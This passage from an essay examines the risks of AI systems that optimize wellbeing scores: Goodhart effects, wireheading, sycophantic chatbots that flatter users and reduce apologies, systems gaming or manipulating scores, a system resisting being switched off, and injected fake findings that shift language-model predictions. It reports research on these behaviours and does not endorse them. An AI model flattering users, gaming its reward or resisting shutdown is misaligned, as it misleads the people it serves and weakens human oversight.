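Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. A system that maximizes happiness alone will end up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases. Beauty can't fall below 0, which limits the damage. Compactness is also too strict, because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can do harm on those views too.

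Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every possible world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximizing the target will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. In Neth's example, the condition holds for the world that starts with 3 units of each good and fails for the one that starts with 2. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, so the steps of a scale don't have to be equal.

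For a life satisfaction score, the omitted features might include freedom, true beliefs, and the welfare of children, foreigners and future generations, whom the survey doesn't ask. Most people would probably agree that a world without freedom would be worse than this one, however satisfied its inhabitants said they were. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters would disagree, and wouldn't count freedom as an omitted feature. The mathematics describes only where the process ends, so neither paper can be used to predict how soon a real system would start to do harm.

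### Weights

A target can include everything people care about and still give the wrong weight to each thing. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about work at Dovetail Research, describes a theorem on such targets. The theorem implies that, for some set of wrong weights, a system will aim for the worst of the outcomes in which no good can increase unless another decreases. For example, a restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many terrible meals as it can.

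That is the worst case, but Neth's example can also show the effect of smaller errors. In it, the true weights on happiness and beauty are equal. The table shows where a system would end up if it used other weights.

| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
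| Beauty omitted | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness reduces the true value by less than 3%, while a tenfold error reduces it by about a quarter. Moderate errors do little harm here because extra happiness soon becomes very hard to produce. If it stayed easy to produce, the same errors could do much more harm.

Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball argue in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* that single wellbeing questions get the weights wrong, judged by people's own preferences. In an earlier study, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests they care about income for reasons that their satisfaction ratings don't capture. Ratings may also give too little weight to the future or to people in other countries. A well-meaning government that maximized life satisfaction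 might then spend too little on education and foreign aid. Even if life satisfaction had tracked overall wellbeing well before, it would become a less accurate measure as the neglected areas got worse.

Their remedy is to ask about many aspects of life and weight the answers by what people would choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, model it on national accounts, which use prices to add up quantities of different goods:

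change in index = sum over all aspects of (weight × change in the aspect)

The weight is the aspect's marginal utility, or how much the person values one more point of it. Aspects of life have no prices, so the researchers infer the weights from hypothetical choices. If someone is indifferent between 2 more points for the happiness of their family and 6 more points for having their traditions honoured, a point of family happiness has three times the weight of a point for traditions.

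Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, estimated such weights for 126 aspects from 574,282 choices by 896 Americans. A point of life satisfaction had only about twice the weight of a point of the average aspect, and the other standard wellbeing questions had similar weights. Aspects related to family, financial security and health typically had 5 to 20 times the average weight, and among parents, children's health had 67 times the average. If people cared only about their own life satisfaction, they would never give up any of it for something else.

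The exact figures are less convincing. It's easy to imagine a child getting healthier, but hard to imagine becoming more satisfied with life while nothing else about it changes, and people may undervalue what they can't picture. A point of children's health may also be a bigger change than a point of satisfaction, though the researchers' broad conclusions held when they repeated the analysis in standard deviations instead of points. Few parents would want to admit to trading away their child's health, and aspects that sounded more admirable did get higher weights, but how admirable an aspect sounded explained only 15% of the variation in weights. In the 2012 study, which used a different list and had about 4,600 respondents, happiness and life satisfaction were among the aspects with the highest weights.

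An index like this would still be risky as a target for a powerful system. The formula is accurate only for small changes. Once a family is healthy and financially secure, another point of health or financial security is worth much less to them, so the weights have to change as people's lives do. The weights go out of date unless researchers keep asking people what they would choose, but if they keep asking, the system can raise its score by persuading people to want whatever is easiest to provide.

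The weights also depend on whether people answer as individuals or as citizens. In the 2025 study, global public goods and aspects related to helping others had weights in the bottom tenth. But when people in the 2012 study voted on policies for the whole country, they gave high weights to political rights and compassion for the poor.

### Electrodes and the experience machine

The most direct way to raise hedonic balance would be to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres with electrodes or drugs, which AI researchers call wireheading. The textbook section *Happiness* warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness might do this to everyone. Hedonists have the least reason to object. If the pleasure is real and lasts, their theory implies that these people's lives are going very well, even though it looks like a disaster to others. Hedonists would still object to narrowing people's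 horizons if it made them feel worse, whatever score they then reported.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Most desire theorists think people in the machine would be missing something, because they want to write the novel, not just to experience writing it. Objective list theorists would add that these people haven't made a real friend.

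Surveys can't detect this difference. A man who believes he has a loving wife and a brilliant career would answer 7 to every statement on the SWLS and 10 to every positive question on a flourishing scale, including those about relationships. Switching from life satisfaction to flourishing therefore wouldn't stop a system from building experience machines. It might help with electrodes, since someone who knows that an electrode is making them feel wonderful could still say that their life is far from their ideal.

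*Happiness* suggests adding autonomy to the list of things that are good for people, so that a system would rarely be right to impose an experience on anyone. This rules out forcing people into the machine but not persuading them to enter it.

### How hard the system pushes

Most of these scenarios require a system with a lot of power over people's lives. A health ministry might use AI to choose between more therapists and more hospital beds based on their effect on life satisfaction, but it could not use electrodes or control what people know about the world. With only ordinary policies available, the easiest way to raise scores is often to improve people's lives. People report lower satisfaction after losing a job or a partner, and their scores help predict what they do next.

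An example from Arbital partly supports this defence. A powerful AI that maximized smiles might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which have nothing to do with happiness, but a system that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual. Similarly, improving people's states will usually raise their scores, so a weak optimizer that tries sensible things and keeps what works may do a lot of good before it runs out of sensible things to try. The defence is weaker for systems that talk to people, because conversation is also an ordinary way to raise scores, and it can change how people judge their lives.

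Alternatives to wellbeing scores, such as income, engagement and user approval, are also proxies that leave out much of what people value. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems increase people's long-term power to pursue a wide variety of goals, with an aversion to inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest that this might be safer than maximizing utility directly. A system with this goal wouldn't gain by narrowing people's horizons if that left them able to achieve fewer goals. But people can have plenty of options and still be lonely. Heitzig and Potham also want the system to maximize power only "softly", an approach that could also apply to a wellbeing score.

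A system could also treat wellbeing as a limit instead of a goal. *Happiness* describes an "artificial conscience", in which a system pursues some other task while a separate model predicts how each action would affect people's wellbeing. The system is penalized for any action whose predicted effect falls below a set threshold. Prediction errors could still let harmful actions through, but the system would gain nothing by pushing predicted wellbeing far above the threshold.

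A system with wellbeing as its goal would have to stop at some point, and it's hard to know when. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no written objective can fully capture what its designers want, and that nobody can tell in advance how far an objective can be optimized before pursuing it does harm. It concludes that general-purpose AI systems need a firm limit on optimization. Neth suggests running the system until things start to get worse and then switching it off. He admits that the harm may appear late or have other causes, and that the system might resist being switched off. To notice the harm, people couldn't rely on the yearly life satisfaction survey, because the system would be working to keep those scores up. They would have to watch things it hadn't been told to improve, such as suicide rates or the number of people leaving the country.

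## What has been found where AI systems were steered or judged by wellbeing?

So far, people have used wellbeing scores to judge AI systems more often than to steer them. A researcher can measure wellbeing as an outcome by asking people how they are doing some weeks after they talked to a chatbot. A company can use the scores to guide product decisions, such as dropping an update that lowers them. Engineers can also use the score as a training signal, which automatically adjusts the software to raise it. Ways to raise the score without improving wellbeing matter most when the score is a training signal. But a company that tests a hundred versions of a product and keeps the highest-scoring one is also optimizing for the score, though more slowly.

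### Facebook and YouTube

About a decade ago, Facebook and YouTube added measures related to wellbeing to their recommendation systems, the software that chooses what each person sees next. The history below comes from *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Facebook and Google help to fund.

In late 2017 Facebook wrote on its blog that messaging friends could be good for people, while passively scrolling could make them feel worse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". The company already surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. Engineers used such answers to train a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions,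 and the News Feed showed those posts higher.

Facebook used survey answers as a training signal, but the answers were about content and interactions, not about people's lives. Each step away from wellbeing weakens the connection. Suppose the model's predictions correlate 0.6 with the interactions that people call meaningful, and those interactions correlate 0.3 with life satisfaction. If nothing else connects them, the predictions correlate only 0.18 with life satisfaction. The evidence linking interactions to wellbeing came from earlier research on active and passive use, and some of that link may exist because happier people message their friends more.

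Partnership on AI found no public account of how the changes affected wellbeing. Facebook did tell investors that a related change to its video product had cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. The company evidently accepted some loss of engagement, but we can't tell from that whether anyone was better off.

From 2012 to 2016, YouTube tried to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. Around 2015 it began adding measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking system, but it did not say exactly what they measured. When it penalized clickbait, viewing fell at first and recovered within a few months. The recovery was good for the business and perhaps for viewers, but someone can be satisfied with every video they watched and still wish they had stopped sooner.

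The post also recommends that a system's users help choose the wellbeing metric and that companies keep re-evaluating it. Facebook's panel answered a question its members had not helped choose.

### Advice from a chatbot

More recently, researchers have run randomized trials with chatbots. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 British adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers split them among eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how much the instructions stressed safety, how concrete the advice was, and whether the chatbot had the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked about their hobbies instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

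By then, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 60% of the hobby group, because the chatbot gave them suggestions too. Immediately after the conversation, wellbeing had changed less favourably in the advice groups than in the hobby group, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15), where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of wellbeing scores. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). People whose chatbot had their personal details did slightly better than those whose chatbot didn't, by 0.05, but no better than the hobby group.

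Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial shows only that talking about a problem did people no more good than talking about a hobby. This is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Wellbeing was back near its starting level in both groups by the follow-up, so a lasting benefit from either conversation seems unlikely. A single conversation with a 2024 model is also weak evidence about months of use or newer models.

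The wellbeing score came from 90 questions on depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, feelings about work, recent moods and general wellbeing. To get a single number, Luettgau and colleagues fitted one factor, which explained 27.3% of the variation in the answers. A score this broad can miss a benefit in one part of life. For example, if career advice raised ten answers about work by 0.2 standard deviations each and left the other eighty unchanged, the average of the 90 answers would rise by only about 0.04 of its own standard deviation, assuming all the questions depended equally on the factor. That rise is right at the edge of the interval.

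People were assigned to groups at random, so existing differences in how they use the scales can't explain the comparison between groups. Rescaling could hide a benefit only if the advice also made people rate their lives more strictly, and nothing in the trial suggests that. The initial dip is harder to interpret. Twenty minutes spent on a failing marriage might make someone feel worse, or just bring the marriage to mind when they rate their life.

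Response style is a bigger problem for another result. People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than people who said they had not. The researchers point out that some participants may have reported both following the advice and improving because they thought the study expected it. The gap was at least as large in the hobby group (0.17), so it is hard to attribute to good personal advice.

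### Agreement

Chatbots may also tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a web forum whose members had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

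The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants either imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers randomly assigned them replies that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after endorsement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

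| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless preferred the endorsing replies. In the live chat, they rated those replies 0.46 points higher for quality, and their willingness to use the chatbot again for similar questions was 0.61 points higher.

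Neither the scale nor response style is likely to explain these results. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a statistical model that doesn't assume equal steps between points on the scale. They also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, which shouldn't depend on how someone uses the numbers 1 to 7. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

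However, the experiments did not measure wellbeing. "Dependence" in the title refers to trust and a stated wish to use the chatbot again, after a single interaction. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear whether endorsement made people less willing to apologize or criticism made them more willing.

The results still matter for optimizing a wellbeing score. A chatbot that persuades people they were right all along could plausibly lead them to lose a friend and still raise their agreement with the SWLS statement that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments filled in the SWLS.

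*Optimising for Flourishing* describes a longer trial in which Ibrahim and others (2026) assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions. Rescaling may explain this, because after three weeks of constant agreement people may enjoy an evening with friends as much as before but rate it by a stricter standard.

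### Ash

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 people who started using it between January and June 2026. Users answered one question on each topic in the app, at the start and four weeks later. The last column gives the size of the change in standard deviations.

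| Question | Scale | Start | Four weeks later | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| "I have special abilities that others do not" | 1–4 | 2.19 | 2.18 | −0.02 |

The researchers included the last question because they worried that a flattering chatbot might inflate people's opinion of themselves, but they found no sign of this.

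The study had no control group, and life satisfaction could have risen this much without Ash. People often look for help when things are going badly, and many would feel better a month later anyway. In these data, two people who started one point apart were on average only about half a point apart four weeks later. If the people who sign up normally average 6.0, which is still below the international average of 6.7 that the paper cites, then they started about one point below their normal level. Closing half of that gap in four weeks would bring them to almost exactly 5.5. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that such natural recovery could explain part of the change.

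The study also left out everyone who didn't answer the second questionnaire. Those who remained were more active than typical users, and half of them had used Ash for more than 39 hours in the four weeks. People who used it on more days reported slightly higher satisfaction at the end, but those who felt it was helping had more reason to keep using it. All four researchers have received pay or funding from the company.

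Rescaling could also explain some of the improvement. A chatbot built on psychotherapy might teach people to judge their lives less harshly, as Kaiser fears could happen in trials of therapy. The study can't detect this because it used a single life satisfaction question and no vignettes. The number of days out of the house is harder to rescale, and it rose by about a quarter of a day. However, better weather could explain that rise, since most people who join an app between January and June will answer the second questionnaire in better weather than the first.

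Of the systems in these studies, Ash comes closest to being trained with wellbeing as its reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more of some reward. Van Swearingen and colleagues write that in purpose-built mental health systems the reward focuses on "health improvement and clinical appropriateness", in addition to or instead of how much people use and like the product. This is different from rewarding a model for higher life satisfaction scores. The study also doesn't compare Ash with an otherwise identical chatbot trained on a different reward, so its results can't show the effect of such training.

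### An optional mode for long-term wellbeing

*Position*, a paper by Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that companies should deliberately train chatbots for wellbeing. Companies usually train them on people's choices between two replies, which favours replies that please the reader immediately. The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. Replying that the person is probably just busy is comforting and may be true, but weeks of such replies can keep the user from facing the likelihood that the person isn't interested.

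Anderson and his coauthors would leave the ordinary chatbot as it is, but they want companies to offer at least one optional mode that optimizes for long-term wellbeing. In that mode, users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them as a coach would.

To learn whether this works, a company would contact volunteers days or weeks after a conversation. It would use their answers to evaluate the chatbot at first, and to train it only once researchers had validated the answers. It would evaluate whole studies with the SWLS, the PERMA-Profiler and measures specific to the decision the user faced.

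The questionnaires are sensible for whole studies, because random error and most differences in how people use the scale cancel out in the averages of large randomized groups. In the Ash study, the standard deviation of the change in a person's life satisfaction over four weeks was about 2.6 points, so a company would need about 10,000 people using each of two versions of a chatbot to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between them. As a measure of how one conversation affected one person, a later life satisfaction score is nearly all noise. The SWLS would also respond slowly, since two of its five statements are about a person's whole past.

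The paper offers several ways around the delay. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The sycophancy experiments give this choice some support, because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. But a model could learn to mention the other person in every reply without helping anyone. A more demanding method is to train a second model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out for the user. Engineers can use these predictions to give the chatbot feedback earlier, but they still have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

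The most expensive method is to wait for the results and prefer conversations that people regret less. This has the same problem as the SWLS statement about changing almost nothing. If endorsement makes people surer that they were right, a flattering chatbot may do well on reported regret for weeks or months. The paper calls for engineers to set separate limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, and a regret measure would badly need them.

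Some critics think long-term outcomes are too noisy and private to use. The paper's answer is that companies already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and nobody audits its long-term effects. That is a good reason to collect follow-up data, but a weaker reason to train on it before anyone knows how training changes the way people answer.

Other critics object that a chatbot trained to improve people's lives will be paternalistic. Under the proposal, users would choose the mode and could overrule the chatbot or switch the mode off. When the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence. Anderson and his coauthors admit that default settings and labels would still influence people, and want companies to audit these too. Letting people choose the mode makes it harder to evaluate, because those who choose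 it probably differ from those who don't. A company could solve this by randomly giving half of the volunteers the mode first and the rest later.

### Flourishing metrics

*Optimising for Flourishing*, by Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, proposes a way to judge whole companies, policies and AI systems rather than single conversations. It would measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing by combining people's own answers with behavioural and administrative data. A second measure, Return on Flourishing, would compare what a system adds to flourishing with its costs and risks, including what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere.

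The proposal's safeguards prevent a gain in one area from making up for an unacceptable loss in another. Suppose a scheduling system raises financial wellbeing by 8 points out of 100 and lowers relational wellbeing by 5. The average over the six areas rises by half a point, but a rule that no area may fall by more than 2 points would block the system. A company that used *Position*'s questionnaires and looked only at total scores could miss such a loss.

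This design fits the measurement evidence fairly well, because it treats flourishing as a constructed measure with several parts and doesn't require those parts to share one cause. Administrative records also don't depend on how a person uses a 0-to-10 scale, though they can't show whether the person is lonely. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights and the limits. The paper has no data yet for setting the weights, and it proposes that the public or institutions make these choices. This only partly answers the charge of paternalism, because a minority would still live with the majority's idea of flourishing. Users of the optional mode, by contrast, can switch it off.

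The two proposals also differ in what they would do with the score. *Position* would eventually use follow-up answers for training. Ruan and his coauthors say that Return on Flourishing is not a ready-made reward function, and they call for field trials before anyone relies on it for important decisions. They would keep monitoring systems after release, which at least gives slow effects time to show up.

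They also suggest that a decline in flourishing could be an early warning that AI systems are doing harm. The survey answers alone would be an unreliable warning, since average scores did not clearly fall in Germany when COVID-19 arrived or in Ukraine after the Russian invasion.

### Predicting the answers

A system with millions of users can't survey them all for every decision. It would usually have to predict their answers from what it knows about them, and researchers have begun to test how well language models do this.

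Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income, health, education and how free they felt. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. All the methods did worst with people who rated their lives 4 or lower, the people a system meant to improve wellbeing most needs to find.

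High accuracy can hide a failure to identify unhappy people. If nine people in ten are content, a program that always predicts "content" is right 90% of the time but never identifies an unhappy person. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) used 27 questions from a Danish survey to predict whether people were content with their lives. Their program was right 93.8% of the time, but it scored only 73% on a stricter measure that gives the contented and the discontented equal weight.

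The language models' errors were also systematic. They gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and three of the four predicted much higher satisfaction for educated people, although education made little difference after accounting for other circumstances. A system that maximized these predictions would spend too much on education and too little on freedom. The models also missed most of the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, the real differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the predicted ones mostly lay between −0.5 and +0.5.

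Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models made-up research findings that one imaginary influence raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. The influences included having a dinosaur companion and hearing unicorn voices. Three of the four models then gave intermediate predictions for descriptions worded between the two, which the findings had not mentioned. Anyone who can give text to such a model, including another AI system, could therefore raise its predictions without changing anybody's life.

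Those four models are now old. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The spread in the table is the average standard deviation of life satisfaction among people with similar incomes. The last column shows how much average life satisfaction rises with each step on a ten-step income scale.

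| Source | Spread | Reduction in spread | Rise per income step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | – | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 0.28 |

The smaller spread may be correct, because even the best possible predictions leave out whatever the known facts about a person can't explain, so they always vary less than real answers. If the facts explain a quarter of the variation, ideal predictions have half the real spread. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions would be ideal only if the facts explained about 57% of the variation. Regressions on survey data usually explain less than that, so some of its extra spread is probably error.

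The reduced spread is still a problem if someone uses the predictions to describe the population. Suppose average satisfaction is 7 and the answers follow a bell curve. About 8% of people are below 4 with the real spread, but fewer than one in a thousand are with the spread that Claude Sonnet 5 predicts. A government that relied on those predictions might conclude that almost nobody needed help.

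The newer models did better at showing where satisfaction varies most. In the real data, the spread among people in the lowest income group is about 45% above average, and Claude Sonnet 5 put it 58% above its own average. Powdthavee then removed income from the profiles of 2,000 people, and the pattern hardly changed, so the model must have been picking it up from other details. When he instead raised only the stated income, predicted satisfaction rose strongly. That may only reflect that people with higher incomes tend to be more satisfied, so it is not evidence that giving people money would make them that much more satisfied.

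A model trained on survey answers learns to predict the number a person would report, including any quirks in how people like them use the scale. More accurate predictions would still include those quirks. A company could at least check its predictions by asking a random sample of users directly. It would have to keep doing so, because a system that changes people's lives can also change how their circumstances relate to their answers.
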